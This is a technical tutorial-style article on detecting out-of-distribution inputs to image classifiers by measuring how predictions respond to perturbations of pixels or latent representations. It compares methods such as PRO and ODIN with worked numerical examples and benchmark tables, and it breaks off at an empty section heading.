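# Prediction stability under latent perturbation as a test for out-of-distribution inputs

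## What a sensitivity score is, and the terms needed to follow it

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs labels every image "cat" or "dog", even an image of an airplane, because those are its only classes. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different distribution than the training data, so that a system can decline to answer or pass the case to a person. Most methods use the classifier to compute a single number, called an OOD score, and compare it with a threshold. A sensitivity score is an OOD score that measures how much the output changes after a small, deliberate disturbance of the input or of the network's internal activations. A large change counts as evidence that the input is unlike the training data.

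A simpler approach is to use the probability that the classifier assigns to its chosen class, though this number can be badly misleading at face value. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and the top class received an average probability of 91%. Real digits tended to receive even higher values, so the probability still ranked a digit above a noise image about nine times in ten. An OOD score only has to put the two kinds of input in the right order, so its absolute value does not need to mean anything.

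### The network in two parts

It helps to cut the network in two. An encoder turns the input $x$ into a vector of activations $h$, the latent representation, and a head turns $h$ into one number per class, the logits $z$. If the cut comes at the penultimate layer, the last hidden one, the head is a single linear map:

$$z = Wh + b$$

The cut can also come earlier, in which case the head includes all the remaining layers. Softmax then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

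$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax turns logits of 5, 2 and 1, for example, into probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The largest probability, 0.936, is the classifier's confidence. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all three would leave the probabilities unchanged, and any information in the logits' overall level is lost.

Training tends to gather the representations of each class in a limited region of the representation space. The class manifold is the low-dimensional region that the training examples of one class occupy, though the term describes a tendency more than a sharp boundary. Researchers have measured an extreme form of this clustering, called neural collapse, in which the last-layer representations of each class shrink towards a single point. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation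 and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) notes that this collapse often appears on the training set but not on the test set. An ordinary new input may therefore land some way off its class manifold.

### Near and far

An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same distribution as the training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one, usually with classes the model never learned. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training data, while far-OOD inputs plainly differ from it. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the second version of a widely used benchmark, includes tests for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. The near-OOD images come from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, two similar collections of everyday objects, with 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images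 removed because they overlapped with CIFAR. The far-OOD images show digits, textures and scenery.

The line between near and far is somewhat arbitrary, and papers draw it differently. For ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Zhang and colleagues found it too hard to sort OOD data by meaning, so they sorted it by how poorly existing detectors performed on it. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier instead used a separate vision-language model to measure distances between image collections, which gave three groups (near, mid and far). On their measure, a set of photographed house numbers is "mid" for CIFAR classifiers and "far" for one trained on Tiny ImageNet. Because the label depends on both datasets, a result on "near-OOD" inputs means little unless the training set is named.

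We also have to decide whether a change of style makes an input OOD. A blurry photograph of a dog differs from sharp training photographs, but "dog" is still the right answer. Zhang and colleagues call such an image "covariate-shifted" but count it as in-distribution, and they reserve "OOD" for new classes. A detector that flags every blurry dog performs badly by that definition, even though the image statistics have changed.

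### The recipe

Sensitivity scores in latent space follow four steps:

1. Run the encoder on $x$ and record the representation $h$, along with the output it leads to.
2. Add a perturbation $\delta$ to get $h' = h + \delta$.
3. Run the rest of the network on $h'$, with all weights fixed, and record the new output.
4. Reduce the difference between the two outputs to one number, the score.

Suppose an input has logits 6, 2 and 1 before the perturbation and 4.5, 2.5 and 1 after it. The logit shift of the top class is its logit after the perturbation minus its logit before, which is −1.5. Its confidence falls from 0.976 to 0.858. Step 4 can output either measure, and the two may rank a set of inputs differently.

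The method is "post-hoc", meaning that it works on an already trained classifier without retraining it. The main choices are the layer, the direction and size of $\delta$, and how to measure the change. *When Confidence Lacks Concepts* (Chhetri, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) works with medical images and adds a vector that represents typical features of the predicted class. The score is how much that class's logit shifts, and a larger rise is evidence that the image is OOD.

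Other methods keep the idea and alter a step. Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, perturb the image itself. For a score $g$ such as the confidence, they define its sensitivity at $x$ as the largest change that any perturbation within a bound $\epsilon$ can produce:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} |g(x) - g(x+\delta)|$$

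The norm in this formula limits how far any single pixel value may move. The paper's premise is that the change in confidence is larger on average for OOD inputs, because training never rewarded stability there. Its detector searches for the lowest confidence in the neighbourhood of the image, which depends on both the starting confidence and the size of the drop.

One part of the detector in *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) estimates how large a push to a late representation would erase the top class's lead over its four closest competing classes, instead of fixing the push and measuring the response. It divides the lead by the length of the lead's gradient with respect to that representation, which gives the required distance if the network behaves linearly nearby. A short distance means a fragile prediction and a higher OOD score. Another part flips the image or crops it slightly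 and measures how far the softmax probabilities move. All of these methods belong to the same family, although only some add an explicit vector to a hidden layer.

### AUROC and FPR95

From here on, a higher score means an input is more likely to be OOD. Two numbers measure how well a score separates ID from OOD inputs, and a toy set is enough to compute both.

| | Scores |
|---|---|
| ID inputs | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.70 |
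| OOD inputs | 0.35, 0.50, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random ID input. The five OOD and five ID inputs here form 25 pairs. The OOD input at 0.35 scores higher than three of the ID inputs, those at 0.50 and 0.60 score higher than four each, and the top two score higher than all five. The OOD input therefore has the higher score in 21 of the 25 pairs, an AUROC of 84%. Random scores would give 50% on average, and a value well below 50% means that ID inputs tend to score higher than OOD inputs.

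FPR95 (the false positive rate at 95%) is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts as ID when its threshold keeps 95% of ID inputs. With five ID inputs, keeping four would be only 80%, so the threshold must keep all five, which puts it just above 0.70. Three of the five OOD inputs score below this threshold, so FPR95 is 60%.

The AUROC of 84% and the FPR95 of 60% are computed from the same ten scores. The gap comes from the single ID input at 0.70. If that input scored 0.45 instead, AUROC would rise to 92% and FPR95 would drop to 20%. FPR95 depends heavily on the few highest-scoring ID inputs, so it is often a better guide than AUROC to how a detector performs with a real threshold, but it is also noisier on small test sets.

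Papers differ in their conventions. Chen and colleagues, for instance, use scores where higher means ID. Flipping the score's sign and swapping the roles of the two groups leaves AUROC unchanged, as Hendrycks and Gimpel pointed out, but it can change FPR95. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, treat ID inputs as the positives, which gives the definition above. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, also describes AUROC with ID as the positive class. Zhang and colleagues instead treat OOD inputs as the positives. Read literally, their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that a detector rejects when it catches 95% of OOD inputs. On the toy set, this gives 40% instead of 60%, so FPR95 figures from two papers can be compared only after checking which definition each paper used.

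### The scores used for comparison

A new sensitivity score has to beat simpler ones, and five of them recur as baselines:

- Maximum softmax probability (MSP), the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel, is the confidence with its sign reversed, so that low confidence gives a high OOD score.
- The maximum logit score, which Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed for classifiers with many classes, is the largest logit with its sign reversed.
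- The energy score of Liu and colleagues combines all the logits in one formula, $-\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$ in its simplest form.
- The Mahalanobis distance, the basis of *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), is the distance from a representation to the nearest class centre, scaled by how widely the training representations spread in each direction.
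- The nearest-neighbour distance, from *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022), is the distance from a representation to its $k$-th closest training example after scaling every representation to length one.

MSP does not depend on the overall level of the logits, whereas maximum logit and energy do. Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with one CIFAR-10 image and one photographed house number. The classifier's confidence was 1.0 for the first and 0.99 for the second, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

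One pair of images is weak evidence, and the advantage is uneven across whole benchmarks. The AUROC values below, in percent, come from Zhang and colleagues, who used a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Maximum logit | 87.5 | 91.1 | 76.5 | 89.6 |
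| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |

In results from 2023, nearest-neighbour distance leads on CIFAR-10 but falls behind plain MSP on near-OOD inputs for ImageNet, where Mahalanobis distance drops almost to chance. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite later work that fixed much of the Mahalanobis problem by normalising the representations. The ranking of methods is still unstable, however. Gursoy and Mansard tested 15 baselines on four large image networks with images altered to mislead the classifier, and several strong baselines fell close to random guessing on at least one network, though not all on the same one. Beating MSP on one network and one pair of datasets is therefore only weak evidence that a sensitivity score works well in general.

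### Unfamiliar, wrong or ambiguous

People use OOD scores to find inputs from outside the training distribution, wrong predictions, and inputs that fit more than one label. These three purposes are easy to confuse. A picture of an airplane shown to the cat-dog classifier is OOD, and the prediction must be wrong, but the picture isn't ambiguous. A clear photograph of a cat that the classifier labels "dog" is in-distribution, but the prediction is wrong. A photograph of a cat and a dog side by side may well be in-distribution, and either label is defensible.

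Hendrycks and Gimpel treated error detection and OOD detection as separate problems in 2016, although they used the same score for both. The best score for one is often not the best for the other. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that simple probability scores work best for catching misclassified inputs, on both convolutional networks and vision transformers (the two main designs for image models). Other kinds of score were better at detecting OOD inputs. On convolutional networks, scores based on the gap between the top logits did best on OOD inputs near the training data, and scores based on the geometry of the representations became more competitive on inputs further away.

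Ambiguity causes the most confusion in practice. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues observed that a classifier with hundreds of similar classes spreads its probability over several of them, so an image can get low confidence merely because its exact class is hard to determine. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) used scores based on the logits to try to distinguish OOD images from ImageNet images to which human annotators had given several valid labels. The AUROC was only around 0.6. The opposite error, accepting OOD inputs, is also common. Across 14 models trained on ImageNet, such scores accepted more than 60% of OOD inputs on average at the threshold that keeps 95% of ID inputs.

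Their language example shows the difference between an input being OOD and the model getting it wrong. A text model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another had 96.3% accuracy on its own data, and its FPR95 values were above 95% on a different collection called SNLI. That is a near-total failure of OOD detection. But SNLI poses the same task with the same three labels, so the model may have answered some of the accepted inputs correctly. A user who cares about errors would want to know how many before calling the detector useless.

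Li and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about the label and membership of the training distribution are different quantities, and that no adjustment to a logit score turns one into the other. A sensitivity score measures the response to a push, which could in principle make it more informative, but it could also fail to separate ambiguous inputs from OOD ones. An ambiguous ID input often lies close to the boundary between two classes, where a small push can change the answer, so high sensitivity would reflect the ambiguity and not an unfamiliar origin. The multi-label ImageNet pictures provide a direct check, because a score that ranks them as high as OOD images is mostly detecting ambiguity.

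## Deciding whether unfamiliar inputs should respond more strongly

A sensitivity score only works if OOD inputs respond differently to a perturbation than ID inputs do, and researchers disagree about which group should respond more. Chen and colleagues, whose detector searches for the lowest confidence near an image, expect OOD inputs to respond more. An older detector called ODIN is based on the opposite expectation. Both groups have published measurements that support their view. Using the wrong sign would turn an AUROC of 80% into 20%, which is worse than chance.

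### The off-manifold argument

The case for a larger OOD response is short:

1. Training flattens the classifier's output around the training data, so that a small change to a familiar input barely moves it.
2. Nothing constrains the output anywhere else.
3. OOD inputs lie somewhere else.
4. OOD inputs therefore respond more strongly to a perturbation.

Researchers have measured something like the flattening, although the measurements allow more than one reading. The rest is mostly assumption.

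Training affects a network's output even away from the training data. The loss counts only training inputs, but the same weights produce the output everywhere, so training on cats and dogs also shapes the response to an airplane. Even if the output were completely unconstrained there, it wouldn't have to be steep. An airplane might activate very few of the network's units, in which case a small push could leave the output almost unchanged. The argument that unfamiliar inputs should respond more strongly needs the further assumption that a network is steeper where training has not flattened it, and this has to be checked by experiment.

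OOD inputs lie away from the training data in pixel space, but they may not in latent space. An encoder can map a photograph of an airplane and a photograph of a dog to nearly the same vector, a problem researchers call feature collapse. Perturbing that vector then gives nearly the same response for both photographs.

### The ellipse experiment

Novak, Bahri and colleagues tested the flattening claim directly in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018). They trained a 20-layer network 128 times on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and averaged the results. Each layer had 200 ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged.

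Novak and colleagues then moved the input around closed loops in pixel space and measured the network's sensitivity along the way. Some loops were ellipses through three training digits, either of different classes or of the same class. Between the digits, these ellipses pass through pixel blends of them. For comparison, the researchers also used random ellipses, which almost never pass near a real digit.

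Their main measure was the size of the Jacobian $J$, the matrix of derivatives of the class probabilities with respect to the pixels. They used the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. It has a simple meaning. If random noise with a small variance $\sigma^2$ is added to every pixel, the expected squared change in the probabilities $p$ is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|p(x+\delta) - p(x)\|^2 \approx \sigma^2\,\|J(x)\|_F^2$$

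The norm dropped sharply near each of the three training digits but stayed uniform along the random ellipses. It was also lower between digits of the same class than between digits of different classes. This fits the argument if blends of two 3s look more like real digits than blends of a 3 and a 7.

However, this Jacobian describes changes in probabilities, not logits. The predicted class has to change on the way from a 3 to a 7, and where two classes tie, neither can have a probability above 0.5. Confidence is therefore low between classes, and at low confidence the same change in the logits changes the softmax probabilities much more. With two classes, increasing the top logit's lead by 0.1 raises a confidence of 0.5 to 0.525, but a confidence of 0.99 only to 0.991. The dips in sensitivity could therefore appear even if the logits were equally steep everywhere, and the ellipse experiment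 can't distinguish this softmax effect from a difference in the logits' steepness. Novak and colleagues assume in an appendix that the size of the logit gradients varies little between inputs, and they use this to derive how the Jacobian norm depends on the loss.

A second measure in the same experiment avoids softmax. A ReLU network is exactly linear within small regions of the input space, and its slope changes only when some unit switches on or off. Novak and colleagues counted these switches along the loops, and the count also fell near the training digits. Low confidence alone can't explain this, so training seems to make the function simpler around the data. But the count only measures how often the slope changes, so the function could still be steep where the count is low.

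These loops also differ from the inputs that a detector has to catch. The random ellipses consist of noise and the others mostly of blended digits, so neither contains natural images of unseen classes. Novak and colleagues also studied only fully connected networks, and warned that blends of different classes need not lie further from the data on more complex image sets.

### PRO: searching for the lowest confidence

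Chen and colleagues call their detector PRO, for Perturbation-Rectified OOD detection. If $\Delta(x)$ denotes the sensitivity of the score $g$ at $x$ (its largest change within the bound $\epsilon$), their premise is an inequality between two averages:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{OOD}}[\Delta(x)] > \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{ID}}[\Delta(x)]$$

Many individual images can violate this inequality without making it false. It also counts rises and falls alike, whereas the detector only uses falls. Its score is the lowest value of $g$ in the neighbourhood of the image:

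$$g^*(x) = \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} g(x+\delta)$$

If an ID image and an OOD image both start with a confidence of 0.95, and the search lowers the ID image's confidence to 0.94 and the OOD image's to 0.80, a threshold can separate them.

No one can compute this minimum exactly for a neural network, so PRO approximates it:

1. Record the score of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels, and move every pixel by a fixed small step in the direction that lowers the score.
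3. Repeat for a few steps (seven at most in the experiments), recording the score after each one.
4. Output the lowest score on record.

The last step is necessary because moving against the gradient does not always lower confidence. When Chen and colleagues took a large step in that direction, the model's confidence on many OOD images rose.

In plots for CIFAR-10, a single step generally changed confidence more for OOD images than for in-distribution images, in networks with and without special training for robustness. This supports the inequality for those networks, but the plots do not match the two groups on starting confidence.

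The theoretical support covers only half of the inequality. Suppose adversarial training, which trains a network on the worst perturbation it can find for each image, has brought the average worst-case loss on ID inputs below some number $\mathcal{E}$. The loss is the negative log of the true label's probability. Chen and colleagues show that the average worst-case confidence then has a floor:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{ID}}\left[\min_{\|\delta\| < \epsilon} p_{\text{top}}(x+\delta)\right] > e^{-\mathcal{E}}$$

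For example, with $\mathcal{E} = 0.1$, the floor is 0.905. This floor follows from the loss by Jensen's inequality, which here means that the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. The proof assumes that the top class is the true class, but the result holds without this assumption because the top probability is never lower than the true label's probability.

This proof does not cover OOD inputs. The model's confidence on them could be just as hard to lower, in which case the search would not help. For these inputs, Chen and colleagues rely on the off-manifold argument, and on the experiments to show that the confidence falls.

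The table gives their averages, in percent, over six OOD datasets for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. PRO can lower any score based on softmax. PRO-MSP applies it to the confidence, and PRO-GEN to generalised entropy (GEN), which uses the other softmax probabilities as well as the largest.

| Score | Default network, FPR95 | Default network, AUROC | Robust network, FPR95 | Robust network, AUROC |
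|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 37.21 | 89.83 | 32.85 | 91.63 |
| PRO-MSP | 31.38 | 90.06 | 26.36 | 91.62 |
| GEN | 41.04 | 90.30 | 42.85 | 92.14 |
| PRO-GEN | 29.60 | 91.79 | 19.82 | 95.00 |
| Nearest neighbour | 27.52 | 92.19 | 30.04 | 93.27 |

The search clearly helps GEN, cutting FPR95 by more than half on the robust network. It helps plain confidence less, improving FPR95 by about six points on both networks but barely changing AUROC. On the default network, nearest-neighbour distance, which requires no perturbation, beats every version of PRO on average.

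The bound also requires a network to be robust in the sense of having a low loss under worst-case perturbations. Chen and colleagues mainly chose networks that rank highly for robustness to common image corruptions, which is a different property. The results for the robust network in the table come from a single training run, while the default results average three. The robust network's better results are encouraging for PRO, but they don't test the bound.

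The averages also do not show that PRO-MSP did worse than plain MSP on MNIST digits, which are far-OOD for a CIFAR-10 classifier, on both networks. FPR95 rose from 23.64% to 28.73% on the default network and from 19.68% to 27.78% on the robust one. The gains were largest on CIFAR-100 images, where detection is hardest, with FPR95 on the default network falling from 53.08% to 38.22%.

Chen and colleagues tested three more robust CIFAR-10 networks in their supplement. PRO-MSP had a higher average FPR95 than MSP on two of them (23.09% against 21.41%, and 29.12% against 25.15%) and almost the same on the third. Searching for lower confidence therefore does not reliably improve on using the original confidence.

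### ODIN: pushing the confidence up

In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) perturb each image in the other direction, so that it looks more like its predicted class. Their detector, ODIN, uses the resulting confidence as the score. The idea is that the confidence of in-distribution images rises more than that of out-of-distribution images.

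ODIN also divides the logits by a temperature $T$ before applying softmax:

$$S(x;T) = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Ordinary softmax has $T = 1$, and ODIN typically uses $T = 1000$. At that temperature the probabilities are almost equal, but their order still carries information. With $N$ classes, and writing $z_{\text{top}}$ for the largest logit, Liang and colleagues show that

$$S(x;T) \approx \frac{1}{N - \frac{1}{T}\sum_j (z_{\text{top}} - z_j)}$$

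when $T$ is large. If the top logit of a ten-class network leads the other nine by 10 on average, the score is about 0.1009 instead of 0.1. The tiny excess measures the top logit's average lead over its rivals, which ordinary confidence mostly hides once the lead is large.

The perturbation moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the score:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\big)$$

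To see what this does, we can approximate the log of the score by a straight line near $x$. The change is then the dot product of the gradient and the step. The step has the same sign as the gradient in every pixel, so each product is positive and the sum is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute derivatives, the gradient's 1-norm:

$$\log S(\tilde{x};T) \approx \log S(x;T) + \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\|_1$$

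An image with a larger gradient gets a larger boost to its score, so if ID images have larger gradients, the boost separates them from OOD images that started with a similar score. Liang and colleagues found that, for a DenseNet (a type of convolutional network) trained on CIFAR-10, ID images tended to have larger gradient norms than images from most of the OOD sets at $T = 1000$. GradNorm, a detector that uses gradients with respect to the weights, also relies on those gradients being larger for ID inputs.

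PRO's downhill step has the same expansion with a minus sign, so to a first approximation it lowers the log of the score by as much as an uphill step raises it. For the same network, temperature and images, ODIN's step should help when ID inputs have the larger gradients, and PRO's should help when OOD inputs do.

Most of ODIN's improvement over MSP seems to come from the temperature rather than the perturbation. In the 2017 results for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% on cropped Tiny ImageNet pictures. On cropped photographs from LSUN, a collection of scenes, it cut FPR95 from 39.3% to 8.7%, even though the best perturbation size for all three CIFAR-10 networks was zero. The same settings, with no perturbation, cut FPR95 on resized Tiny ImageNet pictures from 40.7% to 14.9%, and the settings with a perturbation lowered it further to 7.5%. *A Unified Survey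 on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) also concludes that the temperature generally improves the separation more than the perturbation does.

Liang and colleagues also chose the temperature and the perturbation size separately for each OOD dataset, using 1,000 images from it. The developers of a real system do not know in advance which OOD inputs it will receive. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) changed the procedure to choose the perturbation size without OOD images.

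In Chen and colleagues' comparison eight years later, ODIN did worse than MSP by both measures on the default CIFAR-10 network, with an average FPR95 of 63.81% and an AUROC of 86.26%. Its results were even worse on the robust network, at 68.73% and 78.77%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to saturation, arguing that ID images already have such high confidence that an uphill step can hardly raise it, while near-OOD images have room to gain false confidence.

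Signs of the near-OOD problem were already present in Liang and colleagues' results. With the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-100 images, ODIN only improved AUROC from 89.0% to 89.8%. With the two datasets swapped, ODIN barely lowered FPR95, from 81.8% to 81.4%.

ODIN's record on ImageNet is more mixed. Chen and colleagues write in their supplement that ODIN's far-OOD performance is lower than MSP's on all four networks, but in the results reported there, ODIN has the higher AUROC on three of the four. On the default network, for example, ODIN reached 89.47% and MSP 85.23%.

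### How temperature can reverse the sign

PRO's main premise concerns the ordinary confidence at $T = 1$, while ODIN's evidence comes mostly from $T = 1000$. The softmax formula shows how much this difference matters. This argument is an inference from the two methods' formulas, not a published finding.

The log of the top probability is

$$\log p_{\text{top}} = \frac{z_{\text{top}}}{T} - \log \sum_j e^{z_j/T}$$

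Differentiating the second term gives the average of the logit gradients, weighted by the probabilities $p_j$ at temperature $T$. Because the probabilities sum to one, we can collect the terms like this:

$$\nabla \log p_{\text{top}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_j p_j\,(\nabla z_{\text{top}} - \nabla z_j)$$

Each bracket measures how steeply the top class's lead over class $j$ changes. The bracket for the top class is zero, so only the other classes contribute, and their weights add up to $1 - p_{\text{top}}$.

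At $T = 1$, this total weight is only 0.01 for an input with a confidence of 0.99, so the gradient nearly vanishes however steep the logits are. At a confidence of 0.60, the weight is 0.40. PRO-MSP uses the probability instead of its log, which multiplies the gradient by $p_{\text{top}}$, but the gradient still vanishes as the confidence approaches one.

At a very high temperature, every probability approaches $1/N$. The rival classes' total weight therefore approaches $(N-1)/N$, which is 0.9 for a ten-class network, whatever the ordinary confidence was. The factor $1/T$ shrinks all gradients equally, so their order depends only on the steepness of the logits.

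An invented example with two classes shows the reversal. Suppose the ID image has the higher confidence and also the steeper lead.

| | Confidence at $T = 1$ | Gradient size of the lead | Gradient size of the log confidence, $T = 1$ | Gradient size of the log confidence, $T = 1000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID image | 0.99 | 3 | 0.03 | 0.0015 |
| OOD image | 0.80 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.0005 |

The OOD image responds almost seven times as strongly as the ID image at $T = 1$, but the ID image responds three times as strongly as the OOD image at $T = 1000$. The network and the images are the same in both cases, so Chen et al. and Liang et al. can both be right about the scores they measured.

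This account also fits PRO's weaker performance on problems with more classes. When Chen and colleagues applied the same perturbation to networks with different numbers of classes, the confidence of ID images changed more in networks with more classes. On the default ImageNet network, PRO-MSP raised AUROC over MSP by less than one point on both near-OOD and far-OOD inputs. ID inputs tend to get lower confidence when there are many similar classes, which leaves them less protected against the perturbation.

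If saturation were the only effect, PRO would mostly measure confidence indirectly, and it would fail on the same OOD inputs that confidence fails to detect. An OOD image with a confidence of 0.99 is on the same flat part of softmax as a confident ID image, so a small perturbation would barely change its confidence either.

### What temperature leaves unexplained

Liang and colleagues also noted in a footnote that, even at $T = 1$, ID images tended to have larger gradients than OOD images with the same confidence. Equal confidence means equal total weight on the rival classes, so by the formula, the difference comes from how steeply the logits change or how that weight is spread over the rivals. The simplest reading is that the top logit's lead changed more steeply around ID images.

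This is a problem for the off-manifold argument because it suggests that training flattens the probabilities near the data but not the logits beneath them. It would also mean that, among inputs of equal confidence, a large response is evidence of a familiar input. The observation doesn't refute PRO, because it concerns local gradients of image networks from 2017, and a search over several steps can behave differently. But it does identify a test that PRO's premise has to pass, which is whether OOD inputs still respond more when confidence is held fixed.

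Some results from Chen and colleagues suggest the opposite. Their variant PRO-MSP-T applies a temperature before searching for the lowest confidence, and their example settings for CIFAR-10 use $T = 1000$. At that temperature saturation no longer protects ID inputs, so if ID inputs had the steeper logits, downhill steps should worsen detection. Instead, the variant reached an FPR95 of 19.95% and an AUROC of 94.78% on the robust network. Their comparison has no unperturbed score at that temperature, so the contribution of the search is uncertain. The energy score, which also uses all the logits, did worse, at 49.96% and 91.39%. Downhill steps therefore seem to help on that network for some reason other than saturation.

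The most informative results are for two OOD sets, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the photographed house numbers of SVHN. The supplement compares ODIN and PRO on these and other OOD sets, using five networks trained on CIFAR-100. The table gives AUROC in percent and uses Chen and colleagues' names for the networks.

| Network | MNIST: MSP | MNIST: ODIN | MNIST: PRO-MSP | SVHN: MSP | SVHN: ODIN | SVHN: PRO-MSP |
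|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 76.1 | 83.8 | 73.3 | 78.4 | 74.5 | 84.4 |
| LRR | 74.7 | 95.0 | 70.4 | 78.9 | 66.3 | 81.4 |
| Binary | 67.0 | 91.1 | 62.9 | 81.0 | 64.4 | 83.6 |
| LRR-CARD-Deck | 70.3 | 80.1 | 64.9 | 84.2 | 84.8 | 86.7 |
| AugMix-ResNeXt | 80.6 | 95.7 | 79.0 | 78.5 | 66.7 | 79.9 |

On MNIST, ODIN beat MSP on all five networks, and PRO-MSP did worse than MSP on all five. On SVHN, PRO-MSP beat MSP on all five, while ODIN did worse than MSP on four. The better direction of perturbation was therefore opposite for the two datasets, even though neither shares any classes with CIFAR-100.

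ODIN also changes the temperature, so the comparison does not isolate the direction of the perturbation. But temperature scaling without a perturbation changed the AUROC by at most 3.3 points on either set, though possibly at different temperatures from ODIN's. The simplest explanation is that these networks respond weakly to MNIST digits and strongly to house numbers, with ID images in between. A handwritten digit on a plain background may activate few of the features a photograph classifier has learned, which would leave little for a perturbation to act on. On this evidence, OOD inputs as a group do not consistently respond more strongly or more weakly than ID inputs.

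Gu, Qiao and Li (2025), in *Gradient Short-Circuit*, examine the gradient's direction rather than its size. They observed that the directions that strengthen the predicted class stay fairly consistent around an ID input but are disorganised or conflicting around an OOD input. A score based on this consistency would not need to assume that either group has larger gradients. It would still assume that gradient directions are disorganised around OOD inputs, which might not hold when the prediction for an OOD input is confident and stable.

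*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports that a score computed from noisy copies of an image detected SVHN slightly better than MSP did, with an AUROC of 0.910 against 0.890. The score did better in 39 of 42 runs. This is weak evidence that OOD inputs are more sensitive, because the result was unexpected and the score averages the noisy copies instead of measuring how much they disagree.

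*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) audits a detector that switches off random attention heads in a transformer and records how the representation shifts. It attributes the poor near-OOD results of an earlier audit to a benchmark that mistakenly counted a class as OOD even though the data used to fit the detector included examples of it. Those earlier results are therefore poor evidence against sensitivity scores. However, the paper also reports its own negative result for the detector, which it presents as directly relevant to the premise behind sensitivity scores. That result may not apply to methods that add a vector to a representation, because switching off a head is a different disturbance.

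Almost all of this evidence comes from perturbing pixels. The same formula gives a stricter result for perturbations of the penultimate layer. The head is linear there, so the gradient of each logit with respect to the representation $h$ is a row of the weight matrix $W$ and is the same for every input. If two inputs have the same predicted class, their log-confidence gradients can differ only because their class probabilities differ, and that difference disappears at a very high temperature. The logits are as steep in $h$ far from the training data as near it, so the off-manifold argument can apply to them only if the perturbation enters earlier in the network.

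## Choosing the layer and the perturbation

Because the final layer is linear, adding the same small vector $d$ to every input's penultimate representation moves every input's logits by the same amount:

$$W(h+d) + b = (Wh + b) + Wd$$

The change, $Wd$, does not contain $h$, so a score based on it is useless.

For example, a cat-dog classifier might have two features, $h_1$ and $h_2$. Its cat logit is $2h_1 - h_2$ and its dog logit is $h_2$. The perturbation adds 0.3 to $h_1$ and 0.1 to $h_2$.

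| | Features | Cat and dog logits before | Cat and dog logits after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat photograph | 4, 1 | 7.0, 1.0 | 7.5, 1.1 | +0.5, +0.1 |
| Airplane photograph | 0.5, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4 | 1.1, 0.5 | +0.5, +0.1 |

All inputs get the same score, so AUROC is 50%. Random noise has the same problem. If every feature gets independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the variance of class $k$'s logit is $\sigma^2\|w_k\|^2$, where $w_k$ is that class's row of $W$. This variance doesn't depend on the input, so averaging over more noise samples only gives a more precise estimate of a constant.

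Some versions of the score break the tie but add no information to the original logits. Recording only the shift of the predicted class gives 0.5 for every "cat" prediction and 0.1 for every "dog" prediction, so the score only encodes the predicted label. The same happens with a fixed vector for each predicted class, such as a concept direction, if only a linear layer follows. Recording the change in confidence separates the airplane, whose confidence rises from 0.55 to 0.65, from the cat, whose confidence barely moves from 0.998. But we can calculate both changes from the original logits and $Wd$ without running the network again.

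A fixed perturbation is informative only if it passes through a nonlinear operation before it reaches the logits. Average pooling, convolution and batch normalisation (which rescales activations with statistics stored during training) are all linear up to a constant, so adding the noise just before them doesn't help. Adding it before a ReLU does help, because the ReLU blocks the noise in units that are switched off, and those units differ between inputs.

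### Dropout before a linear layer

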